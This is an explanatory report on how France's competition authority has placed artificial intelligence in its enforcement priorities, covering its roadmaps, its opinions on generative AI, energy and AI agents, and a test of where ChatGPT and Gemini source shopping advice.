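# Artificial intelligence in the enforcement priorities of France's Autorité de la concurrence

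## What are the Autorité's published priorities, and what force do they have?

The Autorité de la concurrence is France's competition authority, an independent public body that punishes cartels and abuses of market power, reviews mergers and advises the government and parliament. It has announced its priorities publicly since 2019, in recent years through a short document called a roadmap (*feuille de route*). The roadmaps for 2024-2025 and 2025-2026 both put digital markets first and give artificial intelligence its own section. A competition authority treats AI as a set of markets, including chips, cloud computing, data, models and the AI agents that carry out tasks for users. The worry is that a few firms will gain control of one of these markets or misuse the control they already have.

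A roadmap influences which inquiries the Autorité opens on its own initiative and which files its staff take up first, but it is not binding. It imposes no new duties on companies, and the people who decide cases at the Autorité can disregard it.

### The institution and its powers

An ordinance of 1 December 1986 freed prices from state control and created a Competition Council, which became the Autorité in 2009. The Autorité has 206 staff, a Board of 17 members and a yearly budget of €26.2 million, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026).

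French law separates investigation from judgment. The Investigation Services, with just over 120 staff, build the cases, and the Board decides them. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Organisation chart* places the investigators under a General Rapporteur, whom the Minister of the Economy appoints after consulting the Board. Umberto Berkani succeeded Stanislas Martin in that post in April 2025, according to MLex's *Berkani becomes head of investigation services at French antitrust watchdog* (2025).

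Benoît Cœuré, an economist who sat on the executive board of the European Central Bank from 2012 to 2019, has been president of the Autorité since January 2022. His term is five years. On 4 December 2026 President Emmanuel Macron proposed renewing his term (Élysée, *Proposition de renouvellement de Benoît Cœuré à la présidence*, 2026). A committee in each chamber of parliament has yet to give its view.

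In May 2026, Berkani described the Autorité's three main powers under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (transcript in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026). The Autorité punishes anticompetitive practices, which are agreements between companies that restrict competition and abuses of a dominant position. It reviews mergers that exceed the French size thresholds but not the European ones, above which the European Commission takes over. It also issues opinions on how competition works in a sector or how a draft law would affect it. The annual report also lists a fourth task, regulating six legal professions such as notaries, which has no bearing on AI.

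A company has a dominant position when it is strong enough in a market to act largely without regard to its rivals and customers. Berkani told the deputies that a dominant position won on merit is not an offence in itself; the offence is using the power it brings to distort competition. He gave the example of a company that is the only maker of high-quality microphones and forces its customers to buy its inferior components too, gaining sales that the components would not have earned on their own.

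Proving dominance can be hard in the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing. Dominance generally belongs to one company in one defined market. When a member of the inquiry asked about Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Berkani answered that where three companies share 80% of a market, it becomes complicated to show that any one of them dominates. He preferred to call such companies "preponderant", a word without legal consequences.

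The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) partly to close this gap. It imposes fixed duties on large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", so the Commission, its main enforcer, doesn't first have to define a market, measure shares and prove dominance. France's SREN law of 21 May 2024 gave the Autorité powers to investigate under the DMA. Competition law still applies alongside the DMA. Cœuré noted in a September 2026 speech, *Le problème à trois corps* (Autorité de la concurrence), that the same conduct can fall under both when a gatekeeper is also dominant. Berkani added that new kinds of abuse must still be identified under competition law, since the DMA only codifies practices that authorities already know.

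### From complaint to appeal

A case starts with a complaint, a referral from the Minister of the Economy, or the Autorité's own initiative (ex officio). France described the early stages in *La hiérarchisation des affaires et le pouvoir discrétionnaire de poursuite* (OECD, 2026), a note for a meeting of competition authorities in June 2026. A procedure office reads each complaint on arrival and looks for obvious defects, such as a complete lack of evidence or facts that are too old. It discusses these informally with the complainant, who may withdraw rather than risk an unfavourable public decision. If the complainant persists, the file goes to the Investigation Services. When the Autorité acts ex officio, it need not give its reasons or notify the companies concerned.

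Investigators can then carry out a dawn raid, an unannounced visit to a company's premises to seize documents. They made three in 2025, according to the press slides for the Autorité de la concurrence's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The General Rapporteur may announce a raid, as happened in the graphics card sector in September 2023, as long as the announcement respects the presumption of innocence. The public therefore often first hears of a case through a raid, which can come years before anyone accuses a company of wrongdoing.

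In the full investigation that follows, case officers define the market, calculate market shares, check whether customers could switch to substitutes, and examine the conduct. If the evidence is too weak, the Autorité can reject the complaint, or close a case that it opened itself, by a reasoned decision under *Article L462-8 of the French Commercial code*. If the evidence is strong enough, the Investigation Services send the company a statement of objections, which is a formal accusation. The company replies, and the Board hears both sides before it rules. Under *Article L461-4 of the French Commercial code*, a hearing officer, who must be a magistrate or someone of equivalent independence, can intervene once the statement has been sent. This officer deals with procedural disputes and reports to the president before the hearing, but has no decision-making power.

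The Board may find no infringement. If it finds one, it can fine the company and order it to change its conduct. It can also accept commitments, which are promises by a company that the Autorité makes binding. The Autorité can fine a company for breaking them, as it did in 2024 when Google failed to keep some of its commitments on paying press publishers.

The Board can order interim measures when waiting for a final ruling would do too much damage. Since 2021, the Investigation Services have been able to request these measures even if no complainant has asked for them. Their first request, in June 2022, concerned services to auction houses. The Board rejected it because it found that the legal conditions were not met, so the General Rapporteur's view of a case is not a reliable guide to its outcome.

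Companies can challenge a decision in the Paris Court of Appeal and then in the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. According to the annual report, by April 2026 the courts had examined 66 of the appeals dating from 2016 to 2023 and confirmed the decision in 62. The Autorité counts some decisions that judges partly changed as confirmed. All eight appeals from 2025 were still pending.

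The whole process takes years. The Autorité opened a case on its own initiative into fuel distribution in Corsica in 2021, and the Board fined TotalEnergies and other suppliers €187.5 million in November 2025. Any appeal comes only after that decision.

### Opinions and fines

In an opinion, the Autorité publishes its analysis of a sector and suggests what lawmakers, regulators or companies might change. It does not find guilt or impose fines, so even a company criticised in an opinion has no order to obey and nothing to appeal. The government, parliament, regulators and professional bodies can request an opinion, and the Autorité can also open an inquiry on its own initiative that may lead to one.

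Most of the Autorité's work on AI has taken this form. It published an opinion on generative AI in June 2024, then a study of AI's energy use, and then an opinion on AI agents, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Opinions are attractive partly because they are faster. The Autorité completed the generative AI opinion after five months of investigation, compared with more than four years for the Corsican fuel case, because an opinion requires no proof that a particular company dominates a market or broke the law. Berkani told the deputies that the purpose is to describe the risks of a developing market in terms of competition law, without immediately looking for offences.

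He kept to the distinction when they asked whether data centre operators could lock up the electricity supply by reserving more grid capacity than they need. The Autorité had identified this as a major risk to competition, he said, but a risk is not yet an anticompetitive practice, which would require conduct by a dominant company. He thought regulation was the main remedy.

Lawyers commenting on LexBlog wrote that the Autorité's opinions typically lay the groundwork for enforcement decisions. There is one clear example close to AI, the opinion on cloud computing that the Autorité published in June 2023. France told the OECD that the Autorité gained expertise from that work before it opened a case, on its own initiative, on graphics cards, the chips on which much of AI runs. The example shows that an opinion can lead to an investigation, but not that it leads to a fine.

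In 2025 the Autorité issued 17 opinions, two of them on its own initiative, and nine antitrust decisions. Five of the nine decisions imposed fines, totalling €379.3 million.

### What a roadmap is

The Autorité de la concurrence's *2024-2025 Roadmap* describes itself as "broad guidelines", published "in the interests of transparency and effectiveness". Its *Roadmap 2025/2026* (2025) also uses the phrase "broad guidelines" and adds that the Autorité has to set priorities because its budget is shrinking. Both name digital markets, sustainability and purchasing power as the main concerns.

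The Autorité sets its priorities each year in consultation with its heads of department. France's note to the OECD lists the factors they weigh, including the likely effects on consumers and companies, the strategic importance of a sector to the French or European economy, what complaints have revealed, and what the government, companies and others expect. The published roadmap shows companies and the public where the Autorité intends to look, and guides its own choice of ex officio cases and opinions. France added that the roadmap is not a straitjacket (*carcan*), because the Autorité can act in other fields whenever circumstances justify it.

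Outside observers give the documents no more weight than that. Business at OECD's *Case Prioritisation and Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026), a submission on behalf of business, describes such plans in general as "directional". The lawyers on LexBlog thought the French roadmaps serve less to announce new action than to take stock and communicate better. This is fair, since much of the text reports on cases already under way. But a roadmap also contains some promises with dates that readers can check, such as an opinion due before a given summer.

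Companies' obligations come from the French Commercial Code and Articles 101 and 102 of the EU treaty, so a practice is equally illegal whether or not the roadmap names its sector. A company cannot defend itself by arguing that the Autorité had announced other priorities. The Board says it decides cases only on the merits of the file.

France dates the first annual roadmap to 2022, but the later ones have not kept to a yearly rhythm:

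| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2023 | Roadmap for 2023-2024 |
| 27 February 2024 | Roadmap for 2024-2025 |
| 10 July 2025 | Roadmap for 2025-2026, together with the annual report for 2024 |
| 9 July 2026 | Annual report for 2025 and an outlook, with no new roadmap listed |

Digital Policy Alert's *Published French Competition Authority Roadmap 2023-2024* (2023) gives the first of these dates, and the Autorité de la concurrence's *Benoît Coeuré presents the 2024 annual report and the 2025-2026 roadmap* (2025) gives the third. In July 2026 Cœuré again set out priorities for the months ahead. The Autorité's press release, *Benoît Cœuré presents the 2025 Annual Report* (2026), mentions no successor to the 2025-2026 roadmap, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

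Vogel and Vogel (2026) reported in *Les grandes orientations de l’Autorité de la concurrence pour l’année 2026* that the Autorité had announced a narrower focus for 2026, with three main lines of action: large-scale retail, merger control and the overseas territories. AI was not one of them, although the Autorité opened its inquiry into AI agents in January 2026. The 2025-2026 roadmap is therefore still its latest full statement of priorities.

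### Rejecting a complaint as low priority

The Autorité's separate power to refuse a complaint because the matter is not a priority does have legal effect. The OECD's *Case prioritisation and prosecutorial discretion by competition authorities* treats setting high-level priorities and deciding on individual cases as different levels of choice. The French power comes from the ECN+ directive, a 2018 EU law that strengthened national competition authorities, and France added it to the Commercial Code in May 2021. Before then, the Autorité could reject a complaint for weak evidence or lack of jurisdiction, but it could not reject a sound one merely because its staff had more important work.

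When the Autorité uses this power, it must hear the parties, give reasons and publish the decision, and the complainant can appeal to the Paris Court of Appeal. The Autorité cannot use it on referrals from the Minister of the Economy.

In October 2022 the Autorité published a notice on how it would apply the test. It weighs the interest of a case against the resources that the case would consume, and judges that interest by four factors:

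- how serious the alleged practice is
- how much business it affects
- whether the case would settle a new legal or economic question
- whether intervention would be strategic, which it may not be if a court or a sector regulator is better placed to act

A sector's place in the roadmap is not among the four. By June 2026 the Autorité had used the power four times, most recently in March 2024, and never in a case about AI. Press retailers made the first complaint, about the commissions that La Poste paid some tobacconists for selling stamps. The broadcaster Mediapro made the second, against Canal Plus, and the Autorité de la concurrence (2023) rejected it in October 2023. Mediapro was in liquidation and mainly wanted compensation. The third case concerned television transmission, a market that a regulator was already supervising.

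In the fourth, the retail cooperative U complained about its rival Carrefour, in a sector that the Autorité's roadmap listed as a priority under the heading of purchasing power. The Autorité rejected the complaint because U had not established the facts and because the dispute was contractual and belonged elsewhere. France concluded more generally in its note that a complaint does not become a priority just because its sector is one.

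Most choices between cases are made without a public decision of this kind. Each year the General Rapporteur chooses which files the Investigation Services will handle first, and can revise the selection during the year. Matching a published priority counts in a file's favour, but the General Rapporteur also considers the risk that evidence will disappear, the novelty of the question and the number of staff available. Other files wait, and the General Rapporteur may suspend some of them. Opinions and requests for interim measures need many staff at once, and France gave them as examples of work that can force a change in another case's timetable. An inquiry into AI for an opinion can therefore delay an investigation that could lead to a fine.

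## How did the two roadmaps treat AI, and how did Benoît Cœuré present them?

Between its roadmaps of February 2024 and July 2025, the Autorité moved AI to the top of its digital priorities and expanded its passage on AI from about 120 to 210 words in English. Most of the later passage reviews past work. The only new work on AI markets in it is an analysis of access to energy, with no date. Cœuré made a fuller case in his editorials and speeches, where he used AI as a prime example of how competition supports the economy.

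### The wording of the two texts

The digital chapter of the Autorité de la concurrence's roadmap for 2024-2025 starts with the DMA, whose obligations were due to apply to gatekeepers from 6 March 2024. French law had not yet defined the Autorité's role in enforcing it. The chapter then describes the "eruption" of AI into business and consumer applications, before listing cases against digital companies.

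The Autorité said it was worried that the biggest digital companies could control access to what others need to deploy AI: data, funding, processors, storage and computing capacity, cloud services and skills. A new developer has to buy or rent much of this, sometimes from a company with a competing model. The Autorité de la concurrence's annual report for 2024, *Boldly Shaping the Future* (2025), gives examples of what might follow, all familiar from older digital markets. A supplier might force customers to take a second product with the one they want, favour its own services over rivals', or restrict access to data.

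In 2024 the Autorité made one specific commitment on these markets, which was to issue an opinion before the summer. It listed its investigation into graphics cards separately, among its cases, but linked it to AI by calling the cards "a key input for the cloud and artificial intelligence". It also warned that it would not hesitate to order interim measures against digital companies again.

AI opens the digital chapter of the Autorité de la concurrence's roadmap for 2025-2026. The introductory statement of priorities also lists AI next to digital markets, which the 2024 version had mentioned without AI. The passage on AI begins with the AI Action Summit in Paris and the Chinese company DeepSeek's launch of an open-source reasoning model, both in early 2025. Such a model works through problems in steps, and others can download and run it. The roadmap then summarises the June 2024 opinion on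 generative AI. The Autorité declares that, drawing on this opinion and its earlier one on the cloud, it is "ready to act".

That phrase is not tied to any company, practice or date. The lawyers on LexBlog quoted it but thought it was still unclear how any investigations into AI would take shape. The annual report says only that the expertise gained on AI will help with future cases, so "ready" seems to mean informed and willing, rather than about to accuse anyone.

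The absence of graphics cards from the 2025-2026 roadmap is more surprising, because Cœuré's editorial in the annual report, presented the same day, described the graphics card investigation as still ongoing. The most likely explanation is that most of the cases in the new roadmap had either just ended or were due for a decision in 2025, and this one did not fit either group. Anyone who relied on the roadmap alone would have missed an open investigation into the hardware that AI runs on.

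The roadmap describes Google's fine of March 2024 as a fine for breaking commitments on press-related rights, while Cœuré's editorial presents it as one of the first sanctions in the world for a practice linked to training an AI model. Both descriptions are accurate, because Google had used press content to train its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, without telling publishers beforehand. The number of "AI cases" an authority can claim therefore depends a good deal on how it describes its cases.

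### Why DeepSeek and energy came in

Cœuré had welcomed new companies such as DeepSeek on 11 February 2025, at the business day of the Paris summit. He saw them as evidence that several technical routes were open, so that AI need not become an endless race for size that shuts out smaller developers. He still argued against waiting, saying that it is too late to intervene once a market has tipped, meaning that it has settled irreversibly around a few companies.

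The planned energy analysis follows from the same reasoning. Models that need less computing power also need less electricity. According to the annual report, they might lower some barriers to entry and give companies another way to compete.

The tipping argument supports intervening before a company becomes dominant, but the law on abuse of dominance applies only once it is. To intervene earlier, an authority has to rely mainly on opinions, merger control and, for designated platforms, the DMA. This may be one reason the AI passages in both roadmaps promise studies, while the cases appear under other headings.

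### The Autorité's own use of AI

Both roadmaps also treat AI as a tool for the Autorité itself. In 2024 it planned only to "continue to explore" the use of AI in its procedures, together with other regulators, administrations and courts. In 2025 it promised to adopt its first internal roadmap on generative AI within the year. Staff would identify uses that improve efficiency, develop tools for them, and build a culture of using AI while keeping control of data. In his editorial, Cœuré described a three-year plan with two purposes, detecting anticompetitive practices and improving internal processes.

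The Autorité de la concurrence's shrinking budget gives it reason to want to use AI to detect cartels. Its annual report for 2025, *Anticiper les nouveaux équilibres*, mentions that European competition authorities already discuss this use of AI in a joint working group.

It is unclear whether the Autorité adopted the plan. It seems to have made no announcement by early December 2026, although it had publicly promised the plan and given a year for it. Its long review of 2025, published in January 2026, does not mention the plan. In his editorial of July 2026, Cœuré described modernising the Autorité's tools and procedures, but his examples came from merger control, such as faster handling of simple files. The plan may well exist, since an internal plan need not be public.

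### Cœuré's case for competition

Cœuré has sometimes used much stronger language about AI than that in the roadmaps. On 28 June 2024, the date of the generative AI opinion, *Le Figaro* quoted him as saying that the industry could become "the antitrust museum of horrors" if nobody kept it in check.

His press conference of 10 July 2025 was more routine, judging by the release from the Autorité de la concurrence (2025). He reviewed a year of 314 decisions and opinions and €1.4 billion in fines, then set out the priorities for the months ahead. Digital markets and AI came first among the challenges. On AI, the release mentions only the 2024 opinion and refers readers to the roadmap for the rest.

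Cœuré makes the argument in his editorials, and he had to make it because competition policy was under pressure. In 2024 two former Italian prime ministers wrote reports for the EU's institutions, Enrico Letta on the single market and Mario Draghi on competitiveness. The 2025-2026 roadmap cites both in its opening lines as proof that the European economy lacks competitiveness. Some people conclude that strict competition enforcement is a handicap and that Europe should let its companies merge and grow, with state support, until they can compete with American and Chinese rivals.

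Cœuré takes the opposite view. He wrote in the 2024 report that companies sheltered from competition will never conquer world markets, just as an athlete who has not trained cannot compete at the Olympics. In July 2026 he said that companies invest more and adopt new technologies sooner when competition works well, but that innovation slows when barriers protect established positions, and a few companies collect rents, which are profits that new rivals would otherwise compete away. He added that this idea runs through the Draghi report itself.

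He said the link between competition, innovation and competitiveness was particularly visible in AI. Since the first roadmap, he had added energy to his list of key resources and dropped funding. He argued that if a few companies hold these resources, the effect on markets may be lasting. He therefore wanted competition policy to keep access open, prevent technological dependence and spread the gains from AI across the whole economy.

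Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, summarised some of the evidence for the general claim in a speech at the Autorité's fifteenth anniversary in November 2024, which is reproduced in the annual report. She cited a European Commission review which found that industries with more competition also have stronger productivity growth. But she acknowledged that the evidence on how mergers affect innovation is mixed. Some economists think an intermediate level of competition is best, because companies need some profit to pay for research. Lagarde concluded that experts should judge each case separately.

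The argument works better for AI than for a sector such as telecoms. European telecoms companies want to merge, so strict merger rules visibly hurt them. European AI developers mostly buy their chips and cloud services from American companies, so keeping access to these open helps the developers that industrial policy is meant to support.

Even so, the roadmap attributes Europe's lack of competitiveness mainly to a fragmented single market, too much regulation and the absence of a unified capital market. A competition authority controls none of these, which limits what the Autorité can hope to achieve. The complaint about excess regulation is also in some tension with the Autorité's statement, two pages later, that it is ready to help enforce the DMA.

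In the autumn of 2026 Cœuré said more about the limits of competition policy. In a September speech in Xi'an (Autorité de la concurrence, *2026 National Fair Competition Conference of China*, 2026), he noted that some people want competition policy to contribute more directly to industrial policy, while others doubt that it can cope with AI. He accepted that economic and geopolitical goals are legitimate but thought that governments should pursue them with other tools, and that companies should be able to count on the same rules whatever their nationality. Equal treatment matters for AI because an authority that tries to keep the market open will mostly deal with American companies and could easily be accused of protectionism.

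He took a similar line on mergers in Bonn on 20 November, in the closing speech of the Autorité de la concurrence's *10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence* (2026). He said competition authorities should not lead people to expect them to settle trade-offs that only elected politicians can decide.

EU rules on data, digital services and AI now overlap with competition law. In his speech at the Cour de cassation on 28 September, published by the Autorité de la concurrence, Cœuré argued that authorities can no longer apply each text in isolation. He said that where a gatekeeper is involved, national authorities and the Commission should choose the best instrument case by case, considering how quickly they need to act and how effective the measures would be. The Commission may therefore deal with some AI problems that the Autorité identifies.

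### The G7 summits

Cœuré also raised the subject at the yearly meetings of competition authorities and policymakers from the G7 countries. At their 2023 summit, under Japan's presidency, they adopted their first common position on the competitive risks of generative AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence.

Cœuré also took part in the next summit, held in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024, which concentrated on generative AI. The Autorité de la concurrence (2024) reported that participants discussed who controls the crucial inputs and how partnerships between large digital companies and innovative smaller ones might affect competition. They also considered algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software leads competitors to charge higher prices. The summit ended with a communiqué on fostering and protecting competition in AI. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC),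 was among those who issued it.

In October 2025 the authorities met in Ottawa to discuss algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set prices. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) lists delegates from the EU and every G7 country except the United States. Cœuré confirmed there that France would host a competition meeting in 2026.

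The Autorité hosted that meeting in Paris on 4 December 2026 with the economy ministry's competition and consumer directorate. Its subject was key inputs into AI, according to the Autorité's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cœuré had written in July that the G7 would discuss these questions on the Autorité's initiative. His concern has been steady, as control over inputs was already the main worry in the February 2024 roadmap. G7 summits cannot open cases, so any action remains with each country's authorities and the Commission.

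### How much of the agenda was really about AI?

In January 2026, halfway through the roadmap period, the Autorité de la concurrence restated the three priorities, with digital markets and AI first. It also announced two ex officio inquiries. One would lead to an opinion on conversational agents, such as chatbots. The other was a competitive assessment of AURA and CONCORDIS, two alliances through which supermarket groups negotiate jointly with suppliers.

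Most of the release is about subjects other than AI. Food retail made up almost half of the mergers the Autorité examined in 2025, and the Autorité expected the sector to remain a significant focus in 2026. None of the year's five fines was for a practice specific to AI. Apart from the new inquiry and the restated priorities, AI appears only in the account of the Autorité's advisory work, which included a study of AI's energy and environmental impact.

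The lawyers Vogel and Vogel, who leave AI out of their account of the 2026 agenda, were writing for companies, and the work they describe affects companies directly. Anyone could comment on AURA until 6 March 2026. A proposed increase in the merger thresholds would change which deals companies had to notify. Several overseas cases were due for decisions that could bring fines, whereas an inquiry that leads to an opinion on chatbots carries no comparable risk.

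Six months earlier, lawyers writing on LexBlog had found the 2025-2026 roadmap in line with earlier priorities, but with a clearer focus on AI. They were reading a statement of priorities, whereas the Vogels were describing a programme of work. The Vogels' account was more useful to a company that wanted to know where it might face a decision in 2026, but it was a poor guide to what the Autorité would study.

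Merger control also has more to do with AI than their article suggests. The notification thresholds depend on turnover, so a large company can buy a promising start-up with few sales without telling the Autorité. The Autorité has therefore asked for a "call-in" power to review smaller deals that may harm competition, and its 2024 annual report lists digital technology among the sectors where such deals can hold back innovation. Parliament raised the thresholds in May 2026, and in July Cœuré was still calling for the new power as the logical counterpart to that increase. The Vogels oppose it because companies could no longer tell in advance whether a deal was subject to review.

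AI stands out in the advisory work of the Autorité de la concurrence. In her preface to the 2025 annual report, Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for competition, singled out the energy study as perhaps deserving particular attention. The inquiry into conversational agents grew to cover AI agents more generally, including those that shop on a user's behalf, but the Autorité still issued its opinion quickly, about six months after announcing the work. It had given itself until the end of 2026 to publish its assessment of AURA, and until 2027 for CONCORDIS.

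## What did the announced inquiries into AI find?

In its June 2024 opinion on generative AI and its December 2025 energy study, the Autorité found that a few large companies control much of what AI developers need. In its July 2026 opinion on AI agents, it found that some of these companies could soon control how shops, publishers and other online businesses reach their customers. Nearly all its recommendations rely on existing rules.

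### Generative AI

This work began with the cloud, the renting of computing power over the internet. At the Assemblée nationale's hearing in May 2026, the chair said the Autorité had found in its June 2023 cloud opinion that Amazon, Microsoft and Google led the sector and had enough money and linked services to hold back competitors. AI developers rent much of their computing power from the same three companies.

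The Autorité opened its inquiry into generative AI in February 2024, consulted the industry and published Opinion 24-A-05 on 28 June. The opinion describes the supply chain. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell graphics processors to cloud companies, which rent them out. Developers use this computing power and large amounts of data to train models, and other businesses build services on the models. Google is active at every stage, from chips to its chatbot Gemini, while Anthropic gets computing power from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which offer competing services.

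Training a model takes computing power, data and expertise that few newcomers have. Companies that responded to a new consultation in 2026 confirmed that these barriers remain, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*.

In 2024 the Autorité was particularly worried about chips. Developers program Nvidia's processors with Nvidia's own software, CUDA, and cannot easily move code written for it to another maker's chips. A supplier whose customers would struggle to switch could raise prices, ration supply or favour some buyers. Cloud providers attract start-ups with free credits, and technical obstacles can then make it expensive to leave. The largest platforms also have data that others cannot obtain, from their own users and through deals with publishers.

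A large company can also absorb a competitor without buying it, in ways that may escape merger control. It can hire most of a start-up's team, as Microsoft did with Inflection in March 2024, or take a minority stake and sign a partnership, as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

Members of the parliamentary inquiry told Berkani about forced purchases and about suppliers that locked customers in and then raised prices, in one case by up to 800%. He replied that these were the practices the Autorité had identified in its cloud and AI opinions. It had already dealt with companies favouring their own services in telecoms and energy, where the owner of an essential network also competes with companies that depend on it.

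Most of the remedies proposed in 2024 needed no new law. The Autorité wanted competition authorities to use all their existing powers, and the Commission to consider applying the DMA to cloud services that give access to AI models. It also wanted the state to keep investing in public supercomputers and to let private developers use them for a fee. The suggestion closest to a new rule was to change the form on which gatekeepers must already report acquisitions to the Commission, so that they would also disclose minority stakes.

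Barennes and Belle, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, argued that the opinion went beyond preliminary analysis and clearly stated the Autorité's priorities, which companies could use to check their conduct before any decision. This is sensible advice for a company's lawyers, but it was less useful as a forecast because the Autorité followed the opinion with more advisory work on AI.

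### Energy

On 17 December 2025, the Autorité published the energy analysis it had promised in July. *French Competition Authority's New Thinking On How The Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, describes it as the first work of its kind by a big European competition authority.

A data centre needs land and an electricity grid connection, and the connection can take five to seven years in congested areas. A company that reserves more capacity than it needs keeps competitors waiting. Large digital companies can also sign long-term contracts for electricity on preferential terms. If an established energy supplier offers such terms only to some customers, the others may pay more or be unable to build.

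The Autorité also saw an opportunity for smaller developers in what it calls "frugal AI", which uses fewer resources and does less environmental damage. Customers can choose a frugal service only if they can compare environmental footprints. The Autorité therefore warned against unfounded green claims, refusals to publish data and attempts to manipulate the standards for measuring footprints.

Addleshaw Goddard concluded that grid capacity reservations and long-term power contracts could now face competition scrutiny, and that authorities are ready to intervene early "even in the absence of formal dominance findings". Intervention without such findings is plausible for power contracts, since an agreement between two companies can break competition law even if neither is dominant. It is more doubtful for reservations, which a company makes on its own.

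That fits Berkani's preference for regulation on this point. Several companies could hoard capacity at once without any of them being dominant, and a rule cancelling unused reservations would apply to all of them.

The Autorité had also promised an opinion on online video creation for 2025. The slides for its July 2026 press conference date the opinion to February 2025, but the year is probably a mistake, because the opinion's number, 26-A-02, belongs to the 2026 series. The opinion is marginal to the Autorité's work on AI. When the Autorité listed its earlier work on the subject in July 2026, it named the cloud and generative AI opinions and the energy study, but not this one.

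### From inputs to services

The Autorité announced its inquiry into conversational agents on 9 January 2026. It held a public consultation from 29 January to 6 March, which drew about 40 contributions, and heard Google, OpenAI, the retailer Cdiscount, the travel site Skyscanner and the broadcaster TF1, among others. It issued its opinion on 17 July, and an English text followed on 28 September. The opinion uses "AI agent" broadly, to include ordinary chatbots as well as systems that act for the user. It leaves out the relationship between agents and search engines, a large omission given that Google runs both.

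The Autorité de la concurrence moved on from inputs partly because the best models had become more alike. OpenAI had a clear lead in early 2023, but by 2026 Google, Anthropic and others had largely caught up, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind. The Autorité warned that model rankings are imperfect, but concluded that competition can shift to the quality of an agent's answers and the services connected to it. It also thought competition could still work better in this young sector than in older digital markets.

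The sector is already concentrated, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together holding more than 84% of it worldwide in May 2026. The figure comes from the data company Sensor Tower, via a news article, and the Autorité does not specify whether it measures users, visits or something else. Because the share is combined, it raises the same difficulty in proving dominance as in the cloud sector.

An AI agent needs a generative model, good data and enough computing power for inference, which means using the trained model to produce answers. A developer can train its own model, download an open-weight one or pay to use someone else's through a programming interface (API). Amazon's cloud marketplace offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200, so launching an agent is much easier than training a model.

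But a developer that uses an API depends on a supplier that may also be a competitor. The supplier can raise prices, change the model or forbid customers from using its output to build a competing one. Governments can also restrict access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

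Inference is expensive because its cost grows with use. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a task that an agent carries out in several steps can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. The Autorité cites estimates from the consultancy EY that an answer cost about 4 US cents in 2023, while a complex task organised by an agent costs $1.20 on average in 2026.

### Reaching users and keeping them

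The Autorité found that new providers of AI agents have more difficulty growing than entering the market, mainly because established companies can put their own agents in front of people who already use their products. Google can install Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners use. Microsoft can build Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta can put its agent into WhatsApp, which has three billion users. Heavy use also produces data that helps improve the agent.

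OpenAI and Anthropic are counterexamples, as the Autorité acknowledged, since both became leaders without controlling the whole supply chain. The Autorité also noted that agents, unlike social networks, do not become directly more useful to each user as more people join. But OpenAI had the advantage of being first, and Anthropic relied on partners that already had business customers, while a later entrant might have neither advantage.

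Some respondents to the consultation objected that competition was already strong because people switch easily and often use several agents. The Autorité agreed that using several agents limits lock-in, but replied that this does not make one agent an easy substitute for another. An agent stores earlier conversations and working instructions, which a user can lose by switching. Since March 2026 Anthropic has promoted a tool for importing this memory from another agent, and Google now offers a similar one in France. Both tools depend on the old agent exporting its memory, and its developer could instruct it not to.

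### The experiment with ChatGPT and Gemini

To see where agents get their shopping advice, the Autorité put 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini between 20 and 30 May 2026. An AI model wrote the questions and staff checked them. In 350 "discovery" questions, an imaginary customer was looking for electronics, household appliances, transport or a hotel. In the other 200, the customer followed up on electronics and appliances by asking for specific offers with prices. The Autorité used the companies' APIs with web search switched on, and recorded which sites each agent consulted or cited.

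| Result | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches per discovery question | almost always 4 | 2.8 on average |
| Most consulted site, 350 discovery questions | Reddit (306) | YouTube (68) |
| Most consulted site, 200 follow-up questions | Reddit (171) | Idealo (174) |
| Different sites used, 100 transport questions | 42 | 112 |
| Different sites used, 50 hotel questions | 152 | 276 |

The choice of agent strongly affects which sources the advice is based on. ChatGPT often turned French questions into English searches, so it relied more on English-language sites. Gemini relied more on French shops and price comparison sites such as Idealo.

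ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for most questions but cited it in only two discovery answers and no follow-up answers. Users would rarely have known that ChatGPT had used Reddit. A shop's visibility may also depend on online discussions it does not control.

The Autorité de la concurrence reported that ChatGPT used Reddit for 87% of discovery questions but only 49% of follow-ups, which asked for prices. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because it divides the 171 follow-ups that used Reddit by the 350 discovery questions instead of the 200 follow-ups. The correct share is about 86%, so ChatGPT relied on Reddit almost as much for follow-ups as for discovery questions.

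Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, more than any other site for discovery questions, but it consulted Cdiscount, an independent retailer, almost as often (66 times). This is not evidence that Google favours its own services. The Autorité says the results have no statistical significance and that the agents may behave differently in their consumer apps. It published the data and code so that others could improve the test.

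### Shopping through an agent

In July 2026, agents available to the French public could recommend products but sent customers to the shop's website to complete the purchase. The Autorité expects this to change. Google and OpenAI have each launched a protocol, a common technical language that lets agents read a shop's catalogue, fill a basket and place an order.

If AI agents handle more of the purchase, shops may come to depend on them for customers. Agents account for less than 5% of traffic to French shopping sites, but that share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030, according to *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's press release on the opinion. The forecast comes from some of the companies that answered the consultation, and should be treated with caution. Shoppers already use intermediaries such as search engines and price comparison sites, yet about 48% of visits to shopping sites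 in early 2024 were still direct.

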